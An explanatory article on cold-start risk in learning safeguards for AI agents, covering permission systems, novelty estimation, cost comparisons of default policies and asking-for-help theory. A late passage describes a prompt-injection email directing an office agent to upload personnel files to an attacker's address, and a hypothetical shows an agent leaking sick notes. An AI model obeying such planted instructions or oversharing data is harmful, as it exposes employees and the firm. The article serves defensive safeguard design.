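# Cold-start risk when an AI agent's safeguards learn sensitivity from use

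## How safeguards learn what is sensitive, and why the first encounter is exposed

Cold-start risk is the danger that an AI agent does harm before its safeguard has learned what to protect. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions such as sending email, editing files, making payments or running commands on a computer. A safeguard is a component that allows, blocks or holds those actions before they take effect. Some safeguards apply fixed rules. Others learn which data, places and actions are sensitive from the agent's activity and from the approvals, corrections and complaints of the people it works for. A learning safeguard improves with use, but it has no experience at first, and none that applies when the agent enters a situation nobody has yet judged. Its cold start is the period when it has too little experience to classify what the agent encounters.

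### Agents and tool calls

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, defines agents as systems that combine a language model with ordinary software to call and run external tools. This division of labour matters for safety because the model produces only text and, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "never runs anything on its own." To send an email, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the email tool and fills in the recipient, subject and attachment. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next.

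A safeguard sits between the request and its execution. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, call the two sides the planner and the executor and place a checkpoint between them. The checkpoint either forwards the action or sends it back with a reason, so that the planner can try something else. It has limited information, because a tool call contains the recipient and the attachment but usually not the purpose.

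### Why nobody can list the sensitive cases in advance

Whether a tool call is acceptable seldom depends on the tool alone. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that deleting an email may be right or wrong depending on what it contains, whether the user wants to clear out junk or erase something sensitive, and whether the account is for work or personal use.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) bases its test of office agents on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which gives a more exact account of information sharing. The theory describes a flow of information by five parameters: the person the data concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of data, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the data passes. Changing one parameter can change whether the flow is appropriate. For example, a personnel manager may routinely send an employee a letter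 about their new salary, but sending the same letter to someone at the next desk would be a leak.

A context is the set of circumstances that determine whether an action is acceptable: the data, the tool, the resource's owner, the destination and the purpose. It is sensitive if an unchecked action in it could cause harm that the user or organisation would not accept. It is unclassified while the safeguard has no learned verdict about it.

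Sensitive contexts are hard to list in advance, partly because there are so many. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that recommends trips, where a complete list of permitted inputs would have to name every destination and landmark. Disagreement between users is a worse obstacle, because a longer list would not resolve it. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. It would stop a traveller from booking through a small specialist agency, yet still allow sharing for a traveller who never wants the details shared.

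People tend to disagree most about sharing the data that could do the most harm. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an imagined assistant might share. Answers varied most for account credentials and employment details, with a standard deviation of 0.498, where an even split between yes and no gives 0.5. Answers about passports and bank details varied almost as much, while the figure for music listening history was 0.125. Medical test results were an exception, with fairly broad agreement at 0.244. On the whole, though, a designer can rely on other people's answers only for harmless data.

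Before a safeguard has learned what is sensitive, the model's general judgment about what to share offers only partial protection. Fu and colleagues gave nine models office tasks in which a search returned both material the recipient needed and material the recipient should not see. The models disclosed at least one forbidden item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which had the lowest disclosure rate, also passed on only 53% of what the recipient needed. These models are at least a generation old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. But even a better model cannot deduce a firm's unwritten rules if nobody has told it about them.

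### One turn of the learning cycle

In a hypothetical example, an office agent at a small firm has access to email, shared files and payments, and makes about 200 tool calls per working day. In its first six months, it has made about 25,000 calls, dealing with invoices, meeting notes and travel. The office manager now asks it to send the quarter's salary figures to the firm's outside bookkeeper. The figures are in a personnel folder that the agent has never opened, so this is a first encounter, meaning the first time the agent acts in a given context.

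1. The agent attaches the whole folder to an email. It contains pay slips, but also sick notes and two disciplinary letters.
2. The safeguard compares the call with its stored lessons. One of them allows invoices to the bookkeeper, and none mentions personnel files. The decision therefore falls to the base safeguard, the general-purpose check for contexts about which the safeguard has learned nothing. It scans for passwords and malicious links, finds neither, and allows the email.
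3. The bookkeeper opens the attachment and reads about an employee's illness.
4. Two days later the office manager hears of it and reports the email as a mistake.
5. Software turns the report into a lesson with a wider reach than the single email: salary figures may go to the bookkeeper, but other personnel records may not leave the firm.
6. The next quarter the agent tries the same thing. The lesson matches, and the safeguard blocks the email.

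*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) builds a safeguard around a loop of this kind, including the fallback to a fixed base check when no stored rule applies. A lesson learned from the first encounter applies only to later ones, so it doesn't help the employee whose sick note has already gone out.

Every step after the third depends on somebody noticing a mistake, and some mistakes are easier to notice than others. When a safeguard blocks a harmless email, the user knows at once, but a leak can stay hidden for months or forever. A safeguard that learns from reports will therefore probably receive complaints about overblocking faster than reports of leaks, and will gradually become more lenient unless its designers correct for this. A safeguard that asks a person before acting gets feedback before the outcome, but interrupts that person.

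The email to the bookkeeper is a miss, a harmful action that the safeguard let through. If the new lesson then stops the agent from sending an employee a copy of their own contract, that is a false alarm, a harmless action that the safeguard blocked. Abaev and colleagues measure these errors as false acceptance and false rejection. The term "false positive" can mean either error. In most work on detecting attacks, it means a false alarm, but Wu and colleagues count a granted permission as the positive result, so their false positives are misses.

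### Four ways of learning, and where each runs out

The simplest way for a safeguard to learn from use is to remember approvals. In Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a permission prompt can include the option "Yes, and don't ask again". When a user picks it for a shell command, the program saves a rule that covers only what the option specified and applies to later sessions in the same project. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session.

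Other safeguards build a memory from reported mistakes, as in the office agent's cycle. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) describes a store of short lessons, drawn from feedback on finished tasks, about what users have and have not authorised. Hedwig, a related system discussed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), turns developers' decisions and feedback into guidelines on when a coding agent should ask for input.

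A safeguard can build a profile of normal behaviour without any complaints. Abaev and colleagues record an agent's tool calls during a trial period they assume is free of misuse, then use the record to determine which tool sequences and inputs to permit.

A system can also predict what a particular user would decide. Wu and colleagues built a predictor that combines the user's past decisions with those of people who have decided similarly.

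All of these run out of specific experience on a first encounter, but what takes over differs a good deal.

| Learns from | Example | Has no learned verdict when | What then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered approvals | Anthropic, Claude Code | no saved rule matches the call | a prompt to the user, or a classifier in "auto mode" |
| Reported mistakes | Kim and colleagues | no stored rule applies | the base safeguard |
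| Profile from a trial period | Abaev and colleagues | the trial contained no such sequence or input | the safeguard treats the call as a violation and raises an alert or stops the agent |
| Predicted preferences | Wu and colleagues | the user has no decision history | a guess from age, education, gender and stated attitudes to AI and privacy |

The first design in the table would interrupt the office manager when the agent reached the personnel folder, which is an ask-first default. The profile would block the email, which is a default-deny. With a memory of mistakes, the result depends on what the base safeguard checks for. The outcome of a first encounter therefore depends on a choice the designer made in advance, and the months of learning hardly affect it. The choice can also vary by tool within one system. Claude Code does not ask before ordinary file reads, which amounts to default-allow.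 An office agent with the same defaults could open the personnel folder without asking and face its first check only when it tried to send something.

The predictor is a special case because it always produces an answer. With no history, its answers matched the user's decision 66.9% of the time, and it wrongly granted 30.6% of the requests that users had refused. A history of one to four queries raised accuracy by 10.8 points. With the full history, at most 16 queries, accuracy reached 85.1% and the rate of wrong grants fell to 15.2%. Accuracy alone is a bad way to judge a safeguard at cold start, because participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests (69%). A rule that granted everything would therefore have matched their decisions slightly more often than the predictor did with no history, while getting every refusal wrong.

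A missing verdict is in one respect easier to handle than a stored lesson that is too broad, because software can detect that no rule matched and switch to something more cautious. An overly broad lesson does match, so there is no such signal. If the office agent's safeguard had learned "files may go to the bookkeeper" instead of "invoices may go to the bookkeeper", it would have matched the personnel folder to an old approval and let it through as familiar. Michael and Roesner found two systems that turn a user's choices into policy on the assumption that a decision made once holds in all future circumstances, with no way to prevent or undo the change. Too little data can also make rules too broad. When Abaev and colleagues derived rules from only ten samples, the rules accepted practically any input. A safeguard can also fail in the opposite direction, handling a context it has already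 learned about as if it were new. This can happen in *SafeCoEvo* because a later task benefits from a lesson only if the retrieval step selects it.

### Three things called cold start

On day one the safeguard has not yet learned which contexts are sensitive, so it treats the office agent's invoices and personnel files alike as unclassified. This cold start is easy to foresee, and the owner can plan for it with a trial period or closer supervision. It also fades as the safeguard learns.

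Even an experienced safeguard faces a cold start whenever the agent enters a new context. The agent encountered the personnel folder after 25,000 calls, none of which were relevant to it. A new tool, a new client or a reorganisation can create the same exposure, however long the safeguard has been in use. Later exposure is probably also riskier, because after six quiet months few people are still checking the agent's work.

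Experience from other areas of life can mislead a safeguard. Most participants in the study by Wu and colleagues were fairly consistent across areas, but one shared data readily for travel, health and the smart home, and tended to refuse in finance, shopping and social matters. The predictor matched 49.0% of that person's decisions, about the same as chance.

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) uses the term for a different problem, which is that the model itself is less safe at the start of a session. All seven models tested were least safe when a harmful request was the first task, and 9 to 52 percentage points safer after 20 ordinary tasks. The experiment did not include a safeguard that learns, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. A model well into its session may still email the sick notes, because ordinary tasks do not show what this firm regards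 as private. A safeguard that has already learned that the notes are private can block the email even if it is the first call of the session.

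## Measuring the exposure on first encounters

The damage from a cold start depends on how often the agent enters an unclassified context and how much harm it does there before someone notices. The owner can estimate the frequency from a log of tool calls, often to within a percentage point or two. The harm is much harder to estimate because it depends on how reliably people notice and report mistakes, and no published measurement of that seems to exist for office agents.

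### How often something new appears

The standard tool is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while working on German ciphers during the Second World War. It gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind that has not appeared before, such as a new species or a new word. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, state a formula that, for contexts, becomes:

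chance that the next context is new ≈ number of contexts that appeared exactly once ÷ number of observations

For an agent, each tool call is an observation. Suppose the office agent makes 1,000 calls in its first week, and 250 contexts appear exactly once. The chance that the next call enters a new context is then about 25%. Suppose that after ten weeks and 10,000 calls, 600 contexts have appeared exactly once. The chance has fallen to 6%, but at 1,000 calls a week the agent still has about 60 first encounters a week. These figures, like all those for the office agent, are illustrative.

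The contexts already in the log can be used to measure the ones missing from it. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) explain the Good-Turing estimate as a test that removes each call from the log in turn and checks whether its context appears anywhere else. If it doesn't, that call would have been a first encounter for a safeguard that had learned from all the others. The share of calls that would have been first encounters is exactly the Good-Turing estimate.

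If the calls are independent, the estimate is quite accurate. Its bias after n calls is at most 1/n, and Rajaraman and colleagues proved that its mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n for large n. The square root of that bound puts the typical error at no more than 2.5 percentage points after 1,000 calls and 0.8 points after 10,000. The real error is often smaller, and the owner can estimate it by also counting the contexts that appeared exactly twice. If 200 contexts did so in the 10,000 calls, the typical error would be about 0.3 points.

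The rate falls slowly because most work has a long tail of contexts that are each very rare but together make up a noticeable share of the calls. A context with probability p on each call is still unseen after n calls with probability (1 − p)^n. After 10,000 calls, the agent has almost certainly encountered a given context that comes up once in 1,000 calls, but there is a 90% chance that it has not encountered one that comes up once in 100,000. An office may have thousands of contexts that rare, such as a refund to one particular customer or a sick note from one particular employee.

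In the example, ten times as much experience cut the rate by only a factor of about four. If the rate kept falling at that pace, it would be about 3.4% after the 25,000 calls of the first six months. After 100,000 calls, or nearly two years, it would be 1.4%, and the agent would still have about 14 first encounters a week. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post about self-driving cars, likewise warns that if surprises on the road have a heavy-tailed distribution, it may be impossible to make a car safe just by driving it and fixing failures as they occur.

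### What counts as the same context

The novelty rate depends heavily on how finely the owner divides contexts. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 432,510 tool calls that coding agents made for 43 developers over about eight months. The agents used more than 80 different tools, but for each of the two products studied, three tools made up over 80% of the calls. If the owner defined contexts by tool name alone, even 80 tools that had each appeared only once would give a novelty rate of just 0.02%.

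That figure would be falsely reassuring, because one of the most common tools runs shell commands and can do almost anything on a computer. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) therefore recommends looking at the commands themselves as well as the number of shell calls. Zhu and colleagues removed the contents of the calls from their public data to protect privacy, so an owner has to do this finer count on their own logs.

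Contexts can also be too narrow. If the exact wording of an email is part of the context, nearly every call is new and the rate approaches 100%. A sensible context covers the same calls as one of the safeguard's lessons, because a lesson protects only the calls it matches. For the office agent, a context might be the combination of tool, data type, folder owner and recipient role. Whole areas of life, such as travel, are probably too broad. Wu and colleagues found that, for travel tasks, people gave standing permission to share data in 43.9% of cases involving a calendar, but only 17.8% of cases involving a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans.

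Some safeguards look for similar cases instead of exact matches. The owner can still leave out each call in turn, but must check whether any other call in the log is close enough to count as a match. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good-Turing estimate in this way. In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) studies a related quantity, the chance that the next observation resembles something that appeared exactly k times. With k = 1, this is the chance that the agent's next context is close to one with a single precedent. Yi proved that the worst-case error in estimating this chance shrinks with more data at the same rate as in the classical case, even when neighbourhoods overlap.

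However, too broad a definition of similarity can hide the exposure. If the personnel folder counts as similar to the invoice folder, the estimate will miss that exposure, just as a safeguard would if it learned too broad a lesson.

### What a new context costs under default-allow

Under default-allow, an action in an unclassified context goes ahead unless a rule forbids it. Most new contexts are harmless, but in a sensitive one the agent may do harm on every use until somebody reports it and the safeguard learns. Suppose people notice and report each use with probability q, independently of the other uses. The first use always happens. The second happens only if nobody reports the first, which has probability 1 − q, the third has probability (1 − q)², and so on. These probabilities sum to 1/q, the expected number of harmful uses up to and including the first one reported.

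With q = 0.2, that is five uses. If each costs 500 dollars, a sensitive context costs 2,500 dollars before the safeguard recognises it. If 2% of new contexts are sensitive, the office agent's 60 first encounters a week include 1.2 sensitive contexts on average. The expected loss is:

first encounters per week × share that are sensitive × loss per use ÷ q = 60 × 0.02 × 500 ÷ 0.2 = 3,000 dollars a week

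Some of the loss occurs after the week of the first encounter, because some contexts may not come up again for months. The figure is also much higher at launch. At the agent's 25% rate after its first 1,000 calls, the same calculation gives $12,500 a week.

First encounters account for 600 of the 3,000 dollars, and the other 2,400 comes from repetitions that nobody has stopped yet. Better reporting that doubled q to 0.4 would halve the total to 1,500 dollars. It could never bring the total below 600 dollars, however, because a report comes only after the first use. To reduce that part, the owner needs a better base safeguard or a different default.

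The share of new contexts that are sensitive is usually the least certain of these numbers, apart from q. The owner can estimate it by having someone review a random sample of new contexts. If three of 150 sampled contexts were sensitive, the best estimate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 6%. The weekly loss could then be from about 600 to 9,000 dollars, whereas an error of 0.8 percentage points in the novelty rate would change the loss by only 400 dollars. Reviewing more contexts is therefore likely to be more useful than refining the Good-Turing estimate.

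The average loss per use can also mislead, because an average of 500 dollars could mean 99 uses that cost nothing and one that costs 50,000. Some harms, such as an outsider reading about an employee's illness, have no sensible price. For these, the owner can count harmful actions instead of dollars lost, which gives six a week in the example.

### Where the estimates fail

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future work will resemble past work. A new client or payment tool can suddenly break this assumption, and nothing in the log will show it beforehand. Agents' tools have changed quickly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools, using download counts to approximate use. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use that went to tools for taking action, as opposed to reading or analysing data, rose from 27% to 65%. A novelty rate measured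 while an agent mostly read files would be a poor guide to the same agent's behaviour once it could send messages and make payments. One simple check is to count how many of this week's calls entered a new context and compare the number with last week's forecast. If it is far higher, the work has probably changed.

Agents also work in bursts, so their calls are not independent. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, a coding agent averaged 10.8 tool calls per request. If an agent uses each context ten times in a row and never returns to it, one call in ten is a first encounter, but no context appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero. Pananjady and colleagues analyse a similar example in which at least 75% of the probability lies in unseen contexts, yet the average estimate can be close to zero however long the log is. They correct for this by ignoring a window of neighbouring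 calls when checking whether a call's context appears elsewhere. A rougher version for an office agent would ignore other calls from the same job, or count jobs instead of calls.

The safeguard can distort the count. When it blocks an action, the agent may look for another route, so its next action depends on what has already happened. *STADS* (2018) describes a similar problem in software testing, where some programs generate new inputs based on earlier discoveries. This biased the estimates, although the bias shrank over time. Even without this bias, *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the unseen probability can be reliable in relative terms for every distribution. An estimate close to zero is therefore weak evidence that nothing new is left.

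Harm that nobody notices is a bigger problem for the cost estimate. The formula uses a single q, although reporting rates can differ widely between contexts. Suppose half of the sensitive contexts have q = 0.38 and half have q = 0.02. The average is still 0.2, but the expected number of uses is 2.6 for the visible half and 50 for the hidden half. The average cost per sensitive context is then about 13,000 dollars instead of 2,500. An owner who estimates q from reported incidents will mostly see the visible half and so underestimate the loss.

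Some evidence suggests that q is low. In a study by Wu and colleagues, an imagined assistant asked participants for permission to share data, including some that the task did not need. Participants were warned that this might happen, but when they mistakenly thought the unneeded data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. They were asked directly about each item, so someone who is not checking the agent's work at all will probably notice less. An owner can measure q by having a reviewer examine a random sample of past actions and calculating what fraction of the harmful ones someone had already reported.

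In live use, reports may also arrive late or not be independent, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. If the agent uses a sensitive context three times a day and the report takes two days to arrive, about six more harmful uses will occur in the meantime. And if the only person who sees the results does not know that they are harmful, repeated use does not make a report more likely.

The 1/q formula also assumes that the agent will keep using the context. If the agent uses it only m times, the expected number of harmful uses falls to (1 − (1 − q)^m)/q, so the 1/q formula overstates the loss. With q = 0.2, the expected loss is about 1,700 dollars for a context that comes up five times and 500 dollars for one that comes up once. The safeguard is not the reason for the lower loss in a context that never recurs, because what it learns there prevents no harm unless the lesson also applies elsewhere.

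The figures so far assume that the agent meets new contexts by accident, but an attacker can choose one on purpose. The usual method is prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. Suppose an email tells the office agent to upload the personnel folder to a web address that the attacker registered that morning. No safeguard has any experience with the address, so the chance that the context is new is effectively 100%, not 6%. The attacker will also look for valuable data, so the 2% and the 500 dollars do not apply either.

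The expected loss from attacks depends instead on how many attempts reach the agent, how many get past the base safeguard and how much the attacker can take. Stein points out that agents are more likely to encounter malicious instructions on the open web or through other general-purpose tools, but can act on them only if they have suitable tools, such as email or payments. The office agent reads mail from strangers and can make payments, so it could both receive malicious instructions and act on them. Attackers can also adjust their methods after a failure. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, cites a study in which Nasr and colleagues used such adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences. An owner should therefore keep attacks out of the weekly average and report them separately.

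### Testing on unseen contexts

Testers often evaluate a learning system by setting aside a random sample of labelled cases and letting the system learn from the rest. For a safeguard, this mostly measures performance in familiar contexts, because other cases from the same folder or client remain in the learning data. To imitate a first encounter, testers have to hold out whole contexts. If the test includes the personnel folder, the learning data must exclude every case involving that folder, even those with a different recipient or wording.

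A program can make far more errors on people it has not learned from than on people it has. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, trained a program to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from phone sensors. With data from two people, its error rate was 2% when the researchers split the records at random, and 27% when they trained it on one person and tested it on the other. The random split put records from both people in the training data, so the program could recognise the person instead of learning what walking looks like in general. With 30 people in the data, the error rate on unseen people fell to about 7%, which suggests that more varied training data helps.

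Fomin found the same problem in classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The study combined 18 datasets and measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 with ordinary random splits, but 0.912 when Fomin tested the classifiers on each dataset after training them on the others, so wrong rankings were about 22 times as common. The gap arose partly because the classifiers could learn which dataset a prompt came from instead of what makes a prompt malicious. Several standard remedies, including reweighting the data, did not close the gap.

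The gap is sometimes smaller. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested a safeguard that judges whether a web agent's actions comply with a policy. Its accuracy was about 93% in the domains it had learned from and 90.8% in held-out domains. Learning to apply a policy probably transfers better than learning one firm's habits.

Results can also differ between accidents and attacks, and a single average would hide the difference. Among the versions that *SafeCoEvo* compares, a static one did best overall on unseen safety scenarios, so continued learning brought no clear benefit there. The system generalised much better to unseen security scenarios, which involve an adversary. This may be because attacks resemble one another more than local rules do.

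The tester should report misses on first encounters separately from later ones. Suppose that 6% of the harmful actions in a test are first encounters, and that the safeguard misses 40% of these but only 2% of the others. The overall miss rate is 4.3%, which alone would not reveal the much higher rate on first encounters. The breakdown matters for the permission predictor that Wu and colleagues built, because its rate of wrong grants was twice as high with no history as with a full one.

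Final accuracy also leaves out the harm that occurs while the safeguard is learning. Some designs need several reports before they change what they block. In the office example, a design that needs three would allow 3/q = 15 harmful uses on average, at a cost of 7,500 dollars per sensitive context, compared with 2,500 dollars for a design that learns from one report. Both could end up equally accurate. Kim and colleagues give a score after each day of simulated use, which at least shows how quickly a safeguard improves. The tester should also add up the losses during learning, including those from blocking harmless actions.

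A test with no misses can still leave considerable risk. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This is about 5% when p = 3/n, so after n trials without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n (the rule of three). After 100 trials without a miss, the true rate could still be about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 such trials, and below 0.1% about 3,000.

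Those trials must be harmful actions in contexts that are new to the safeguard, since harmless actions cannot reveal a miss. They must also be independent. If a tester writes 20 variations on each of five scenarios, and the safeguard handles all variations of a scenario alike, there are only five independent trials. With no misses in five, the upper limit is 45%. The office agent enters only about 1.2 new sensitive contexts a week, so it would need more than a year and a half of live use to encounter 100. The owner will therefore have to write most of the test cases before launch.

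## Choosing what the agent does in an unclassified context

When the office agent first tries to email the personnel folder, its safeguard has no learned verdict about the email but still has to do something with it. The designer can choose among four defaults:

- Default-allow lets the email go unless a rule forbids it.
- Default-deny blocks the email unless a rule permits it. The office manager can then send the salary figures by hand or add a rule.
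- Ask-first holds the email until a person approves or refuses it.
- Limit or delay lets the agent do something smaller, reversible or later. It might save the email as a draft, hold it for an hour or send only the salary spreadsheet.

The safeguard usually learns less from denying or delaying an action than from asking about it. Blocking an action prevents any harm but doesn't show whether the action would have been harmful. The safeguard learns from a delay only if someone reviews the held action or new information arrives in the meantime, as when a mail server makes an unknown sender try again later (greylisting).

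### The arguments for denying and for allowing

The case for denying by default is older than AI agents. In 1965, E. Glaser suggested that computers shared by many users should base access on permission rather than exclusion, a principle known as fail-safe defaults. A file that no rule mentions then stays closed, which is safer because the designers of a large system will overlook some files. Mistakes are also easier to find, because people soon complain when they lack a permission they need, while a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed for years because everything seems to work. *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, an essay that ranks bad ideas by how often they occur, puts "Default Permit" first and calls it "incredibly persistent".

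However, fail-safe defaults suit a shared computer better than an agent. An administrator can usually work out who needs which files, but the office agent enters about 60 new contexts a week, nearly all for good reasons. If the safeguard refuses every time, the office manager will probably switch it off or write very broad rules, such as "files may go to the bookkeeper", which would let the sick notes through. A refusal can also cause harm. If the agent has cancelled the firm's old insurance policy and the safeguard then blocks payment for the new one, the firm is uninsured.

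One argument for default-allow is that most new contexts are harmless (98% in the office example) and blocking actions in them can prevent useful work. Many unfamiliar tools also can't change anything. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 agent tools by how far their effects can be undone, and provisionally judged that 333 (62%) have no effect outside the agent. But a rare loss can outweigh many small gains, so a high share of harmless cases isn't enough to justify default-allow. That share is also irrelevant to attacks, since an attacker chooses the new context.

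### Comparing the costs

A simple rule weighs the two arguments against each other. Let s be the chance that a new context is sensitive, L the loss from allowing the action if it is, and v the value of the work if it is harmless. Allowing gains v with probability 1 − s and loses L with probability s. Denying gains and loses nothing. Denying is therefore better when:

s × L > (1 − s) × v

The two options break even at s = v/(v + L). In the office example, L is 2,500 dollars, the expected loss before somebody reports the problem. Suppose v is 10 dollars, roughly the value of the time the office manager would need to do the job by hand. The break-even s is then 0.4%, or about one sensitive context in 250. The office agent's s is 2%, five times as high, so denying is better than allowing.

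With 60 first encounters a week, 1.2 are sensitive on average and 58.8 are harmless. The expected weekly costs are:

| Default | Assumption | Calculation | Dollars a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | people report one harmful use in five | 1.2 × 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Delay by an hour | each delay costs 50 cents, and somebody catches half of the sensitive cases in time | 60 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 2,500 | 1,530 |
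| Deny | the user has each wrong block lifted at once | 58.8 × 10 | 588 |
| Ask first | each prompt costs a dollar, and the reviewer never errs | 60 × 1 | 60 |

The ranking of allow and deny is fairly robust to errors in s. Denying is at least about as good as allowing across the earlier sample's whole confidence interval for s, about 0.4% to 6%.

The result is much more sensitive to how quickly people correct each kind of mistake. The 2,500 dollars covers five harmful uses, but the 10 dollars covers only one blocked use. If the comparison counted only first uses, allowing would cost 600 dollars a week and denying 588, which is almost the same. The case for denying in this example therefore depends mostly on people being slow to report harmful uses.

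Denying could also cost more than allowing. If nobody lifts wrong blocks, and a typical harmless context would have come up 50 times, each wrong block costs 500 dollars in lost work. Denying then costs 29,400 dollars for each week's new contexts, nearly ten times as much as allowing. A safeguard that denies by default therefore needs a quick and obvious way to lift a block.

The estimate of 60 dollars a week for asking, by far the lowest of the options, assumes a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly approves a share m of the sensitive cases, the weekly cost rises to 60 + 3,000m dollars. Asking is cheaper than denying only while m is below about 18%, and real reviewers may well miss more than that. The cost of a prompt also has to include the time the agent spends waiting, which is long at night or during holidays.

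### Harm that nobody can undo

Expected costs are a poor guide when a single mistake is unacceptable. The firm can recover from losing 500 dollars, but it can't make the bookkeeper forget an employee's illness. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses how an agent might avoid irreparable harm, which it calls catastrophe even when the harm is fairly small in scale. The agent in the paper can ask a mentor for help, much as the office agent could ask the office manager.

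At each step of their model, the agent sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks what the mentor would do and does that. The payoff of a step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step, so small risks add up quickly. If the office agent had a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each call, its chance of getting through 10,000 calls, or ten weeks of work, would be only 37%.

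The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. As the number of steps grows, the agent's regret (the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's) should approach zero. The share of steps on which it asks the mentor should also approach zero, so that it gradually becomes self-sufficient.

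In general, no agent can both ask for help rarely and reliably avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent's rate of asking approaches zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe its mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the possible situations into more sections than the agent has questions. An answer about one section gives the agent no information about the others, so it has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a tiny risk, but the agent acts so often that catastrophe becomes almost certain.

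For example, suppose a million decisions fall evenly into 10,000 sections, and the agent asks about 1,000 of the sections. It guesses in the other 9,000 and is wrong about half the time, so it makes about 450,000 wrong decisions. In the simplest version of the proof's construction, each wrong decision carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is then about one in 77,000.

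The result is much better if the mentor's decisions follow a pattern the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies, which a program could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. Technically, the family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the family can fit. They also assume that similar situations have similar answers. Under these conditions, they give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero.

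The algorithm has two parts:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and usually follows one with a high weight. From time to time it asks the mentor at random, even in familiar situations, and lowers the weights of the policies that gave the wrong answer.
2. Before acting, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If there is none, it asks.

The weighting limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. For the office agent, the nearest approved case to the personnel email might be an invoice sent to the same bookkeeper. A good similarity measure would rate the two as very different because their data is so different, so the agent would ask. The random questions suggest that a safeguard should also check occasionally in contexts it treats as familiar, although permission systems usually ask only about new ones.

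### What the guarantee depends on

The assumption about similar cases is that if the agent applies the mentor's answer from one situation to another, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. Without some assumption of this kind, a single wrong answer could mean certain catastrophe, and Plaut and colleagues proved that no algorithm can then succeed in general, even if the mentor's policy is otherwise learnable.

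Whether similar situations carry similar risks depends on how the software describes them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a misleading measure of similarity, and the software would need a description that treated the two spots as very different. Folder names and file types can mislead in the same way in an office, where two folders that are nearly identical in both can hold purchase orders in one and disciplinary letters in the other.

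The guarantee also depends on the mentor's judgment, because regret compares the agent with the mentor rather than a perfect decision-maker. If the office manager would have approved the email with the sick notes, an agent that sends it incurs no regret. The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks and must follow a fixed policy, but real managers change their minds, and two managers may disagree. A firm with a few general principles, such as "personnel data leaves only for payroll", comes much closer to the learnable case than one with an arbitrary exception for every client.

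The 2025 follow-up extends the result to agents whose actions change the situations they meet later. It starts from a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever. Without other information, the agent can only find out which is which by trying one, and it can't undo the choice. Many earlier results avoid this by assuming that the agent can recover or start again. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent in Hell counts as successful because nothing it does there matters. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor from the same position and compare their total rewards. Under the same kind of assumptions about learning and similarity, they prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and how often it asks the mentor for help both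 approach zero, so the agent learns to do useful work as well as to avoid disaster.

Neither result guarantees that the agent will soon stop asking questions. In the original bound, the rate of asking falls in proportion to T^(−1/(4n + 2)), apart from a logarithmic factor, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With four dimensions, halving the rate would take 2^18 (about 262,000) times as many steps. The follow-up's bound reduces this to about 1,000 times. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might do far better. But Plaut and colleagues say in the follow-up that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs, in effect, a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

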